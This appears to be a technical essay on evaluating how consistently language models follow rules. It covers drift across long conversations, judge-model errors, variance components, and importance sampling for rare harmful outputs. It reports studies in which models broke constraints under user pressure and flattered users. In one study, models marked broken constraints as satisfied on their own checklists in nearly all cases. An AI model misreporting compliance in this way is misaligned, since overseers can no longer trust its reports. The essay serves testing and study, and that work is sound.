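| One, given on turn 1 | 26 | up to 12 |
| Three, given on turn 1 | 38 | 25 |
| One, with two more added later | 63 | 40 |
| A random mix of adding and replacing | 27 | 9 |

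The abstract reports losses of 11%, 40% and 9%, but these are close to the best model's results, and a typical model lost more.

The largest drops are partly due to the growing number of constraints. In the third row, the model must satisfy one constraint on turn 1 and three on turn 50. A model that satisfies each constraint 90% of the time, independently, will satisfy all three only 73% of the time. But with three constraints in force, the models also did worse when the constraints had been added one by one than when all three were given at the start, so adding them gradually caused some of the drop.

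*Residual Drift Dominates Contradiction in Multi-Turn Constraint Reasoning* (2026) reports even steeper declines as constraints accumulate. From turn 1 to turn 10, accuracy fell from 93% to 40% for gpt-oss-120b and from 72% to 6% for Qwen3-8B. If each turn added one constraint, and the models kept satisfying each at the turn-1 rate, accuracy on turn 10 would be 0.93^10, or 48%, for gpt-oss-120b and 0.72^10, or 4%, for Qwen3-8B. On that assumption, most of the decline would come from the growing number of constraints, with little sign that the models got worse at following any one of them.

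The judge model in *SEQUOR* recognised 98.8% of deliberate violations but passed only 88.3% of answers written to comply. With three constraints and independent errors, a perfect model would therefore score about 69%. This makes the reported accuracy too low, but a constant error rate can't explain why accuracy fell as conversations went on. Lost context could explain some of the fall, because the software dropped the oldest messages when a conversation exceeded a model's context limit, so some models may no longer have had the rule in their context. But that can't explain the fall in the mixed regime, where every constraint in force was at most 15 turns old.

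### Why a new rule restores accuracy

In two other setups, the user replaced the constraint with a new one every five or ten turns. After each change, average accuracy returned to about its turn-1 level, even on turn 41.

The new constraint is in the latest message, next to the question, and the conversation doesn't yet contain any answers that break it. The old constraint is no longer scored, so a model that had begun to ignore it is not penalized. The recovery is good evidence that 40 turns of conversation did not by themselves make the models unable to follow a rule. How long ago the rule was given, and what the model has written since, probably matter more.

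After the user replaced a constraint, accuracy often fell faster than it had after turn 1. One explanation is that the model drifts back to the style of its earlier answers, which followed a different rule. Canaverde and colleagues didn't test repeating the old constraint at the same points, which would have separated the benefit of a recent instruction from that of a new one.

### Newer models and real conversations

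*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested models released as late as September 2026 against rules meant to stop chatbots from encouraging emotional dependence, for example by flattering users or failing to disclose that they are machines. The test used 969 opening messages and 229 conversations of two to five turns, all based on real chats. Even Grok-4.7, which had the lowest violation rate, broke at least one rule on 32% of the opening messages and in 39% of the conversations.

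The rise from 32% to 39% is weak evidence that models are more likely to break rules in later turns. A conversation counts as a failure if any reply breaks a rule, so longer conversations give the model more chances to fail. Huang and colleagues also selected conversations in which ChatGPT broke a rule in a later reply but not in its first. Both sets favour messages likely to cause violations, so the rates would be lower in ordinary use.

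The ranking of models changed more than the overall trend suggests. Claude Opus 4.7 came 5th on opening messages but 11th in conversations, mainly because it flattered users and imitated casual human speech more often in later turns. An operator who chooses a model based on a single-turn test could therefore pick the wrong one for long conversations.

Every model in this test continued the same conversations, with ChatGPT's original replies as the history, so no model got an easier conversation than another. This also kept models from building on their own earlier violations, a likely cause of further violations.

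### Pressure from earlier turns

Earlier messages in a conversation can make a model less likely to follow a rule that still applies. *IHDec* (2026) found that models followed system-prompt rules less well in conversations than in single exchanges, and worst when the user had contradicted the rule twice. Such conversations can be deliberate attacks or arise by accident from ordinary use.

Kruthof (2026), in *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, studied this with a benchmark called DriftBench. Seven models wrote research proposals from 38 briefs, each with five to eight hard constraints, such as a limit on resources. The main conditions were:

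- **Single-shot:** the model writes the proposal in one turn.
- **Neutral:** the conversation has six turns, and the user keeps saying "Continue."
- **Pressure:** the conversation has six turns, and the user asks for changes such as more novelty or one more component.

The neutral and pressure conditions have the same number of turns but differ in what the user says. Pressure lowered the average score by about 0.33 points relative to neutral, on a scale from 0 to 4 where 4 means the proposal respects every constraint. The control isn't perfect, since the neutral message, "Continue.", also invites the model to elaborate.

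After each of the first five turns, Kruthof copied the conversation and asked the model in the copy to restate the brief. The restatements were 97.3% accurate on average. The errors came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose restatements had hit a length limit, and disappeared when Kruthof raised the limit. The models could therefore find and repeat the constraints while writing proposals that departed from them, although this didn't test memory because the brief was still in the context. Ma and Liu found that GPT-4o still had all 12 key facts right after 142 turns full of distracting text, but Kruthof's results show that a model that can recall a rule may still break it.

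For each model, the middle column of the table shows the change in average score, as judged by Claude Opus 4.6, from single-shot to pressure runs. The last two columns show the share of pressure runs in which the final proposal broke at least one constraint even though the model had restated the brief correctly.

| Model | Change in score | Departures, Opus 4.6 judge | Departures, GPT-5.4 judge |
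|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.01 | 7.9% | 42.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.05 | 15.8% | 68.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.17 | 25.0% | 80.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.30 | 55.4% | 95.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.64 | 75.0% | 98.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | −0.37 | 76.3% | 96.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.70 | 93.4% | 96.1% |

The two judges disagree widely about how common departures are, a general problem discussed in the next section. They agree much more closely about the effect of pressure, and their estimates of the change differ by at most 0.18 points for any model.

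Most of the departures were mild. A run counts as a departure if the proposal stretches even one constraint, and the Opus judge classed 91.1% of departures as stretches rather than clear violations. The departure rates also include runs that would have failed without any pressure. The Opus judge found departures in 7.9% of GPT-5.4's pressure runs, but the model's average score barely changed from single-shot.

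Some departures were serious, though. Human raters who didn't know which model or condition they were rating found at least one outright violation in 7.7% of single-shot proposals and 36.6% of pressure proposals. On the 486 individual constraints checked by both the human raters and a judge model, the raters found 27 violations and the judge found none.

The models' final proposals usually included a checklist of the constraints. When the checklist included a constraint that the proposal broke, the model marked it as satisfied in 223 of 229 cases and never marked it as broken.

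Models departed least from prohibitions, at 2.5%, compared with 19.8% for limits on resources. Gamage's conclusion would predict the opposite. The result makes sense because the user asked for additions, and adding a component tends to use up the budget. It's debatable whether every such departure is a failure to follow the rules, since the user asked for the addition, but the user never lifted the budget limit, and a careful assistant would have pointed out the conflict. Kruthof found explicit renegotiation in only two of 282 departures.

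### Does drift level off?

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that as a conversation goes on, a model drifts to a certain distance from the intended behaviour and then stays around that distance, rather than getting steadily worse. They measured drift as the Kullback-Leibler divergence between each model's next-token probabilities and those of GPT-4.1, which served as the reference for good behaviour. The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ.

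If D_t is the divergence on turn t, they fit the equation

D_(t+1) − D_t = a + b · D_t + noise

The equilibrium is the level at which the expected change is zero, D* = −a/b. Rearranging the equation gives

D_(t+1) − D* = (1 + b)(D_t − D*) + noise

If b is between −2 and 0, each deviation from the equilibrium tends to be smaller than the last. Dongre and colleagues found negative values of b for every model and interpreted them as a force that pulls the model back toward the equilibrium.

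A negative b is weak evidence of such a force. If the divergence on each turn is a fixed average plus independent noise, a lower value will usually follow a high one, the fitted b will be about −1, and the equation will explain about half of the variance. For Llama-3.1-70B without reminders, b was −1.049 and the equation explained 49.4% of the variance, so random variation around a constant level fits the data just as well. For Llama-3.1-8B with reminders, b was −2.444, which would make deviations grow under the equation. These fits come from eight-turn conversations, which contain only seven turn-to-turn changes.

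The more modest claim, that divergence did not climb during these short conversations, is still reasonable. It is compatible with the falls in *SEQUOR*, which took place over 50 turns. But a stable distance from GPT-4.1 doesn't mean that a model is following its rules. In DriftBench, the share of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's pressure runs with a departure from the brief rose from 42.1% on turn 1 to 78.9% on turn 2, and then only to 86.8% by turn 5. The rate roughly levelled off, but at a point where the model departed from the brief in most runs.

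### From turns to whole conversations

A small violation rate per turn can add up to a large one per conversation. If a model complies with a rule on 99% of turns, and turns are independent, then 60.5% of 50-turn conversations (0.99^50) would have no violation and about two in five would have at least one. For 99% of such conversations to have no violation, the model would need to comply on 99.98% of turns.

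Violations that cluster in a few conversations leave more of the others clean. All the models in this table follow the rule on 99% of turns overall:

| Pattern of violations | Clean conversations over 50 turns |
|---|---|
| Never more than one per conversation | 50% |
| Independent across turns | 60.5% |
| Only in 10% of conversations, on 10% of their turns | 90.1% |
| Only in 1% of conversations, on every turn | 99% |

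When 99% of turns comply with the rule, anywhere from 50% to 99% of conversations can be free of violations, as the extremes in the first and last rows show.

Failures are likely to cluster somewhat within a conversation. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested whether a model's past mistakes cause new ones by inserting errors into its history at a controlled rate. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was on turn 100, and larger models were no less affected. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* cites a finding that the effect disappears when models reason before answering. These experiments measured errors on simple tasks, so the results may not hold for safety rules.

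### Reporting results from long conversations

Testers should report compliance by turn, because a single average doesn't show when violations happen. Suppose a model's probability of violating the rule rises steadily from zero on turn 1 to 2% on turn 50. Its average is 1%, and about 60% of its 50-turn conversations have no violations, roughly the same as for a model with a constant 1% probability per turn. But after ten turns, 98% of the first model's conversations still have no violations, compared with 90% of the second's. An operator could keep violations rare with the first model by keeping conversations short.

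Testers should also report the time to the first violation, because one violation may be enough to cause harm. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) borrows a method from medical statistics for this purpose. The hazard h(t) is the probability that the first failure happens on turn t, given that none has happened before. The share of conversations still clean after turn t is then

S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

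Real conversations vary in length, and many end before any violation. The Kaplan-Meier method accounts for this by estimating the hazard at each turn only from conversations that reach that turn without a violation. Suppose 5 of 100 conversations contain a violation on turn 1, and another 10 end there without one. Of the 85 that continue, 4 have their first violation on turn 2. The estimate of S(2), the probability of no violation through turn 2, is then 0.95 × 81/85, or 90.5%. Counting nine violations in 100 conversations would give 91%, because it treats the ten that ended early as if they had passed turn 2. The method assumes that conversations that end early would have had the same risk of a later violation as those that continue, which may be false if users leave when an exchange starts going badly.

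*SaFeR-Steer* (2026) applies this method to the first unsafe reply within ten turns. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) adds the average number of steps before the event, up to a fixed limit. This average is easier to compare between models than a whole curve.

The time to the first violation doesn't measure what happens afterwards, so a third useful result is whether the model follows the rule again after a reminder. This needs a control group that breaks the rule on the same turn and gets no reminder. A model with an independent 10% chance of breaking the rule on each turn will follow it on the turn after 90% of its violations, even with no reminder. Without the control group, the reminder would seem to have caused this recovery.

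Reminders help some models more than others. When Kruthof had models review the brief after turns 2 and 4, the share of pressure runs with a departure fell from 55.4% to 36.0% for Qwen3-235B, but only from 93.4% to 92.1% for Llama-3.3-70B. Dongre and colleagues saw divergence drop immediately after most reminders, but in some cases it rose again within a few turns. Testers should therefore measure compliance several turns after a reminder as well as on the next turn.

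## Separating the sources of variation

The experiments so far each changed mainly one thing, such as the seed, the wording or the length of the conversation, which can make it hard to tell causes apart. Suppose a tester words a request in ten ways, takes one answer to each, and finds two violations. Those two wordings may have caused the violations, or the model may break the rule in a fifth of its answers whatever the wording, or the judge may have misjudged two answers that followed the rule. To tell which, the tester has to vary several factors in one experiment: many requests, several wordings of each request, several runs of each wording and several judges for each answer.

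### Splitting the variance of a verdict

The first section split the variance of a verdict Y (1 for a violation, 0 otherwise) into a part between prompts and a part between runs. Applying the same rule, the law of total variance, at every level gives four parts:

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | request]) + E[Var(E[Y | wording] | request)] + E[Var(E[Y | answer] | wording)] + E[Var(Y | answer)]

Here E means an average, and the bar means "given". The four parts are called variance components:

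| Component | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Request | How much violation rates differ between requests |
| Wording | How much they differ between wordings of one request |
| Run | How much sampled answers to one wording differ |
| Judge | How much verdicts on one answer differ |

Suppose a hypothetical Model F, scored by a judge that makes no mistakes, has variance components of 0.02 for request, 0.03 for wording and 0.05 for run. They add up to 0.10, which is the variance of a yes-or-no verdict with a violation rate of about 11%. Half of that variance comes from chance differences between runs.

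A tester has to calculate these components, because variances measured directly from the data mix them together. If the tester runs 100 requests ten times each in a single wording, the variance between the requests' averages will be about 0.02 + 0.03 + 0.05/10, or 0.055. That is nearly three times the request component, because it also includes the whole wording component and a tenth of the run component. Statistical software can estimate each component by solving a set of such equations, but only if the experiment varied each factor separately. For example, the wording and run components can't be separated if each wording was run only once.

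Each repeat call also has to generate a new reply. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) describes an experiment that called each judge three times, but 99.8% of the repeat calls turned out to have returned a stored copy of the earlier reply, which made the judges look perfectly consistent.

In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models for uses for a plastic bottle, running each of ten prompts 100 times on each model. The prompt explained 36% of the variance in how original the ideas were, and differences between runs explained 11%. For the number of ideas, the shares were 4% and 34%. Some of the prompts used deliberately different strategies, such as giving the model a creative persona, so the 36% is not the effect of paraphrasing alone. The shares also varied greatly with what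 the researchers scored, so they are no guide to how much wording matters for a safety rule.

### Random and fixed factors

Educational researchers developed generalizability theory for this kind of problem, because a student's essay mark depends on the task and the marker as well as the student. Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out the theory in a 1972 book. Researchers first run a generalizability study, or G-study, to estimate the variance components. They then use these estimates in a decision study, or D-study, to predict how precise other designs would be, for example with twice as many tasks or half as many markers.

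The tester first has to decide which factors are random and which are fixed. A factor is random if its levels in the experiment represent a larger set that the tester wants to draw a conclusion about. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) treats essay tasks and markers as random for this reason, but treats the two types of task as fixed because only those two types are of interest. Testing more levels of a random factor averages out its variation. For a fixed factor, the tester reports the result at each level.

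Requests and wordings are usually treated as random factors, because users will send ones that weren't tested. Temperature is usually treated as fixed. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, gives two reasons for this. A researcher chooses the temperature, so there is no population of temperatures to sample from, and temperature's effect on the output isn't linear. An average over temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1 would also describe a setting that no user gets.

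An analysis can also treat the requests as fixed, which changes what a score means. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the exact questions in a test, and generalized accuracy is performance on all similar questions. Both may have the same best estimate, but the interval for generalized accuracy is wider because it also accounts for how the score would vary with a different sample of questions. Two models can therefore differ significantly on a benchmark without differing significantly on the wider population of questions.

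An operator whose agent handles the same 100 requests every night needs to know how consistently it follows the rule on those requests, which is the equivalent of benchmark accuracy. An operator whose chatbot serves the public needs the equivalent of generalized accuracy, which estimates how consistently the chatbot follows the rule on requests beyond those tested. That estimate applies only to requests similar to the tested ones.

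Keller and colleagues analysed 22 models on three benchmarks. NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the work, includes an example similar to the contrast between the hypothetical Models A and B. The models averaged about 83% both on word problems about tables and on judging whether arguments were logically valid. Compared with the logic task, their results on the table task were more consistent within each problem but varied more from one problem to the next.

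### Three judges and 141 safety items

Messing applied the method to safety verdicts from AILuminate, a benchmark run by the industry group MLCommons, where Messing also holds a position. Each of the 141 items consisted of a prompt and a model's answer. Three judge models each classified every answer as safe or unsafe, eight times for each combination of five instruction wordings and three temperatures. The resulting 50,760 verdicts cost about $12.

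Messing then split the variance of single verdicts by source. The item-by-judge interaction was the largest component, at 43.9%, while the wording of the instructions and the temperature each accounted for less than 5%.

An interaction is an effect that depends on a combination of factors. One judge may be stricter than another overall, and the two may also disagree about which particular answers are unsafe. Only the disagreement about particular answers is part of the item-by-judge interaction.

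Averaging over 141 items cancels most of the disagreement about particular answers, but it doesn't cancel differences in how strict the judges are overall. Those differences therefore matter more for an average than for a single verdict.

The judges disagreed only on borderline cases, roughly 6% of items, where they differed over whether a refusal was good enough. One bad judge doesn't explain the result, since the interaction accounted for 33% to 45% of single-verdict variance whichever judge Messing left out. In a separate comparison, the share was 60.6% for three leading commercial models and 23.8% for the original panel, which included a smaller model, so weak judges don't explain it either.

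The exact percentages are less reliable than the ranking. When Messing reanalysed the single verdicts on a log-odds scale, which suits rare outcomes better, the 44% became 87%.

Messing projects that doubling the number of items would cut the variance of the average by only 17.8%, while using one judge instead of several would raise it by 55%. A design with three judges and three wordings would have about half the standard error of the usual design with one judge and one wording, at nine times the cost. The full experiment cost 120 times as much and reduced the error by only another 3%.

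Adding items without adding judges can make a report more misleading. In Messing's simulations, standard 95% intervals that left out variation from wording, judge and temperature contained the true value 42% of the time with few items and 7% with many. The extra items narrowed the intervals but left them centred in the wrong place.

### Why wording mattered so little

Messing held the tested model's answers fixed while varying the judge's instructions across five wordings and the judge's temperature across three settings. The experiment therefore shows that judges gave similar results under similar instructions, but it doesn't show how the model would have answered a reworded request. Its results need not conflict with the earlier experiments, in which rewording a request or raising the temperature changed many verdicts. The five wordings were also close paraphrases written by Claude Opus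 4.6, and Messing calls the estimate for wording a lower bound.

The estimated effect of wording also depends on which quantity is analyzed. A rewording that causes violations on some requests and prevents them on others hardly changes the average violation rate. Angell and colleagues found rewrites that made a violation thousands of times more likely, but variance gives little weight to rare events, so a rise from one in seven million to one in 700 adds almost nothing to the variance of a verdict. A small wording component is therefore not evidence that every wording is safe.

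*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) added typos, stray spaces, quotation marks, personas and paraphrases to eight standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding. It then split the variance in whether answers were correct into a part between questions and a part between versions of the same question. Differences between versions accounted for roughly half of the total variance for most of the open models, and more than a quarter for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.

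Romanou and colleagues ran each version only once, so, as they acknowledge, these shares are upper bounds on the effect of the changes. The same analysis of Model F would attribute 80% of the variance to the prompt, because it would count the variance between runs (0.05) together with the variance from wording (0.03). The true share is 30%. The error is probably smaller for Claude, which ran at temperature zero.

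Much of the effect also came from damage to the text rather than from rewording. On the multiple-choice tests, the worst word-level change, such as adding typos or splitting words, lowered Claude's accuracy by an average of 6.5 percentage points, while the worst paraphrase lowered it by 0.4. For GPT-5, at its minimum reasoning setting, the figures were 9.3 and 5.7. The experiment measured accuracy, not rule-following, and a typo that makes a maths question harder may have no effect on whether a model refuses to help with a crime.

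### One judge limits what a comparison can show

Testers often want to know which of two models follows a rule better. If the judge happens to favour one model's style of answer, more requests won't help. Anand measured this with 350,000 quality scores of chatbot answers. Reliability here is the share of the variance in average scores that comes from real differences between systems, and testers often aim for 0.8. With one judge and an unlimited number of questions, it can't exceed

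σ_s² / (σ_s² + σ_sj²)

where σ_s² is the variance between systems and σ_sj² is the variance from judges disagreeing about which systems are better. The number of questions doesn't appear in the formula. For MT-Bench, a well-known test of chatbots, the ceiling was 0.60 when Anand drew on nine judges and 0.798 with the six most current ones.

Changing the judges' task helped more than adding judges. When judges compared two answers side by side instead of scoring each alone, the ceiling rose to 0.986. However, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, so testers need to show each pair in both orders.

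Safety scores can also depend on the choice of benchmark. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested models on four benchmarks, with four versions of the software around the models. The reliability of the combined safety score was only 0.25, with an interval from 0 to 0.88, and about 59% of the random variance came from models doing well on some benchmarks and badly on others. An interval that wide gives no support for basing a release decision on the combined score, though it doesn't show that the score is useless.

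### When the judge is wrong

Using more judges reduces the variation that comes from picking one judge, but it doesn't remove mistakes that all the judges share. Kruthof's two judges, for example, disagreed widely about how often models departed from their briefs, and averaging their verdicts would not show which was closer to the truth.

Running a judge model repeatedly doesn't show whether it applies a rule correctly. In *The Stability Trap*, Shergadwala (2026) had four judge models repeatedly check whether the output of two simulated human-resources tools followed the tools' instructions. The verdicts agreed more than 99% of the time, but the reasons often didn't. On some instructions that required counting, such as a word limit, as few as 19% of runs gave the most common justification. A judge can miscount and still be right about whether a text meets the limit, so consistent verdicts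 aren't evidence that it can count.

Two error rates describe a judge that gives yes-or-no verdicts. The sensitivity, s, is the share of real violations it flags, and the false-alarm rate, f, is the share of clean answers it flags. If the true violation rate is p, the judge will report a rate of

q = s·p + f·(1 − p)

Suppose the judge catches 90% of violations, wrongly flags 1% of clean answers, and checks 100,000 answers from a model that breaks the rule 0.1% of the time. It will flag about 90 of the 100 violations and about 999 of the 99,900 clean answers. The reported violation rate is then 1.09%, nearly 11 times the true rate, and only about one flag in 12 is correct. A model that never broke the rule would have a reported rate of 1.00%, so the reported rate hardly distinguishes the two models.

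*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives the point at which a judge's two kinds of mistake cancel out. Expressed as a violation rate, that point is f/(f + 1 − s), or 9.1% for this judge. The judge makes a model look worse than it is when the true violation rate is below that point, and better than it is when the rate is above it.

Solving the equation for p gives a correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978:

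p = (q − f) / (s − f)

With the exact error rates, it turns the reported 1.09% back into 0.1%. In practice, the tester has to estimate s and f by comparing the judge with human labels, and Lee and colleagues include the uncertainty in those estimates. With n judged answers, m₀ human-labelled clean answers and m₁ human-labelled violations, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[ q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)²·f(1 − f)/m₀ + p²·s(1 − s)/m₁ ] / (s − f)²

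When violations are rare, most of the uncertainty in the corrected violation rate comes from the judge's false-alarm rate, f. If the judge flags 10 of 1,000 clean answers, the exact interval for f runs from 0.48% to 1.83%. The corrected violation rate is 0.68% at the low end of that interval and negative at the high end, which in practice means zero. To estimate a true rate of 0.1% to within half its value, the tester would need about 190,000 human-labelled clean answers.

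Having people read the flagged answers takes much less work. In the example, they would read 1,089 answers and confirm about 90 violations. Dividing 90 by the sensitivity of 0.9 gives the true number, 100. The false-alarm rate no longer matters, but the tester still needs a set of known violations to get a good estimate of the sensitivity.

That estimate matters because judges can also miss most defects. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied judges of customer-transaction agents and found a sensitivity of around 20%. If such a judge flags 10% of replies and raises no false alarms, the true defect rate is 50%. This illustration is rough because the study measured sensitivity by type of defect, not by reply. On one dataset the judge flagged nothing, and without human labels that result doesn't limit how high the true rate could be.

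The correction also becomes unstable when s is close to f, because the denominator is near zero. It assumes that the judge makes mistakes at the same rate on the labelled answers as on the tested ones. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) warns that error rates from a conveniently chosen sample may not carry over. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) makes a similar point about using one set of human labels for several models. If a new model phrases its refusals in a way that raises the judge's false-alarm rate from 1% to 1.5%, the old correction would put the model's violation rate at 0.66% when the true rate is still 0.1%.

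### How to spend 1,000 calls

Variance components are most useful for planning a test. With I requests, W wordings of each and R runs of each wording, the variance of the average violation rate is

request/I + wording/(I·W) + run/(I·W·R)

For Model F, still with a perfect judge, a tester could spend 1,000 calls in any of these ways:

| Design | Variance of the average | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
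| 1,000 requests, asked once | 0.00010 | 1.0 points |
| 250 requests, 2 wordings, 2 runs of each | 0.00019 | 1.4 points |
| 100 requests, 10 wordings, 1 run of each | 0.00028 | 1.7 points |
| 100 requests, 1 wording, 10 runs | 0.00055 | 2.3 points |

Sending 1,000 different requests once each estimates the average most precisely, because every call adds a new request, a new wording and a new run. Running 100 prompts ten times each is the least precise, even though the run component is the largest. All four designs include 1,000 runs, so they reduce the run component equally, but they differ in how well they average out requests and wordings.

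These figures treat requests and wordings as random. If the tester cares only about the exact prompts in the test, only the run component counts, and the standard error is 0.7 points in every design.

Differences in strictness between judges can increase the standard error. If judges' average strictness varies with a standard deviation of two percentage points, using one judge adds 0.0004 to every variance in the table and raises the standard error for 1,000 requests from 1.0 to 2.2 points. Having three judges read each answer would lower it to 1.5 points.

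A tester won't know the size of each component in advance. Messing suggests a pilot with at least 30 items, two wordings and three runs of each, or about 180 calls, which is enough to identify the largest component. The design with 250 requests can estimate all three of Model F's components during the test itself, though its average is somewhat less precise.

None of the four designs shows much about any single prompt. If 1,000 prompts are each run once, the tester can't tell whether a second run would get the same verdict. Ten runs per prompt are better but still far too few to show that violations are rare. Bringing the upper bound on one prompt's violation rate below 1% takes 299 runs without a violation, so the whole budget would cover only three prompts.

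## Estimating rare violations and forecasting them at scale

As an earlier section explained, even a rough estimate of a one-in-a-million violation probability takes tens of millions of samples if the tester just counts violations. Violations this rare still matter for a popular chatbot. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, cite a report that ChatGPT receives over 2.5 billion messages a day. If one in a million of those messages led to a violation, there would be about 2,500 violations a day.

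Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate tiny probabilities from far fewer samples, and to use small tests to forecast how bad the worst prompt will be in a large deployment.

### Ten thousand answers to each request

Angell and colleagues, who measured the effect of rewording on harmful requests, also measured how much a short test can miss. They gave five models the same 313 harmful requests in their original wording. For each request they took one greedy answer and 10,000 answers at temperature 1, and a judge model scored every answer for harm. The table shows the share of requests that drew at least one harmful answer:

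| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B looked nearly perfect under greedy decoding, but it gave at least one harmful answer to about three-quarters of the requests when each was asked 10,000 times. The model was still very likely to refuse most of these requests on any single try. Even a request with a violation probability of one in 10,000 has a 63% chance of producing at least one violation in 10,000 answers.

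The number of samples also changed which model looked safer. With few samples per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but the order reversed after 1,000 samples. This can happen when one model has a moderate violation probability on a few requests and the other has a tiny one on many. Two hypothetical models show the effect:

| | Model G | Model H |
|---|---|---|
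| Violation probability | 1% on a fifth of requests, zero on the rest | 0.05% on four-fifths of requests, zero on the rest |
| Requests with a violation in 10 answers | 1.9% | 0.4% |
| Requests with a violation in 1,000 answers | 20% | 31% |
| Requests with a violation in 10,000 answers | 20% | 79% |
| Average violation rate | 0.2% | 0.04% |

After 10,000 answers, Model H looks four times worse than Model G, but a user who asks once is five times less likely to get a violation from H. The 10,000-answer figure is the right measure of safety against someone who will keep asking, and the average rate is right for ordinary use.

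### Importance sampling

The full experiment took more than three million answers per model. To reduce that number, Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They sampled answers from a copy of the model altered to break the rule much more often, then corrected for the difference between the copy and the original.

Let y₁ to yₙ be answers from the altered copy, and let h(y) be 1 if answer y breaks the rule and 0 otherwise. The estimated violation probability is

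p̂(x) = (1/n) · Σ w(yᵢ) · h(yᵢ)

w(y) = P_original(y | x) / P_altered(y | x)

The weight w is the original model's probability of producing that exact answer divided by the altered copy's. Each probability is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens. If the copy produces a harmful answer 5,000 times as often as the original does, that answer counts as 1/5,000 of a violation. The estimate is right on average as long as the copy can produce every harmful answer that the original can.

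Suppose a model can break a rule in two ways, A and B, with a total probability of 0.0001. The table shows two possible altered copies:

| Kind of violation | Original model | Well-matched copy | Weight | Poorly matched copy | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.00002 | 0.1 | 0.0002 | 0.5 | 0.00004 |
| B | 0.00008 | 0.4 | 0.0002 | 0.0001 | 0.8 |

In 1,000 answers from the well-matched copy, about 500 will be violations, each with a weight of 0.0002. The weights add up to 0.1, and dividing by 1,000 gives 0.0001, the correct violation rate. The standard error is about 3% of the estimate. Ordinary sampling would need about 10 million answers to be as precise.

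The poorly matched copy breaks the rule just as often, but almost always in way A. In about 90% of tests with 1,000 answers, B never appears, and the estimate is around 0.00002, a fifth of the true value. In most of the other tests, B appears once, and the estimate is about 0.0008, eight times the true value. The estimates are right on average, but none is close. The weights don't reveal the problem, because a test that misses B has about 500 violations with equal weights, which looks like a precise result.

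In practice, the reduction in samples is smaller than in the well-matched example. Angell and colleagues matched the estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples using 10 to 20 times fewer, and found that 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000. They also used harmless but leading questions to measure how often two models flattered the user or made up facts. The method was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for flattery, which was rarer than made-up facts.

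The accuracy check left out requests that produced no harmful answer in 10,000 ordinary samples, so it supports the method's estimates only down to roughly one in 10,000. The method also produces much smaller estimates, such as about one in 200 billion for one request to Phi-4, which nobody could confirm by ordinary sampling. For the same request, the estimate for Qwen2.5-7B was exactly zero, which means only that none of the sampled answers was harmful. One rewording of that request had a violation probability of 14%.

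Importance sampling also requires access to the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The tester needs the weights to make the altered copy, and also needs the token probabilities from both versions. A developer can therefore use the method on its own models, but an outside tester who can only send prompts and receive answers cannot.

### Finding violations that the copy might miss

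In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) point out a circular problem in the method of Angell and colleagues. The method uses examples of the violation to build and tune the altered copy, but if the violation is rare enough, finding those examples takes most of the effort. Yang and colleagues instead train the copy with a signal that shows whether it is moving towards the violation, even before one has occurred. They also penalise the copy for moving too far from the original, to keep the weights stable.

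They tested the method on more than 300 rare events with independently estimated probabilities, some as low as one in a billion. For the simplest kind of event, the appearance of particular tokens, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling at probabilities below one in 10 million, even with training included. The estimates were still imprecise, however. With 128 samples per estimate on the small model GPT-2, 95% of estimates for these events typically fell within a factor of about 16 of the true value.

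These tests are stronger evidence for very small probabilities than a comparison with 10,000 ordinary samples. But a violation such as helping with fraud can take many more forms than the appearance of a token, so the copy can more easily miss some of them. The largest model tested also had only 2.6 billion parameters.

Liu and colleagues' method, weighted ensemble sampling, takes all its text from the original model rather than the altered copy, but devotes more of its sampling to answers that seem to be heading for a violation. Suppose the model starts 100 answers, each with a weight of 0.01. After a few tokens, 98 look like refusals and two look like compliance. The software discards some of the refusals and copies the two complying answers until there are 50 of each. To preserve each group's total weight, it gives each refusal a weight of 0.0196 and each complying answer a weight of 0.0004.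 The model then continues all 100 answers with fresh random draws. If five of the complying answers end in violations, the estimate is 5 × 0.0004, or 0.2%.

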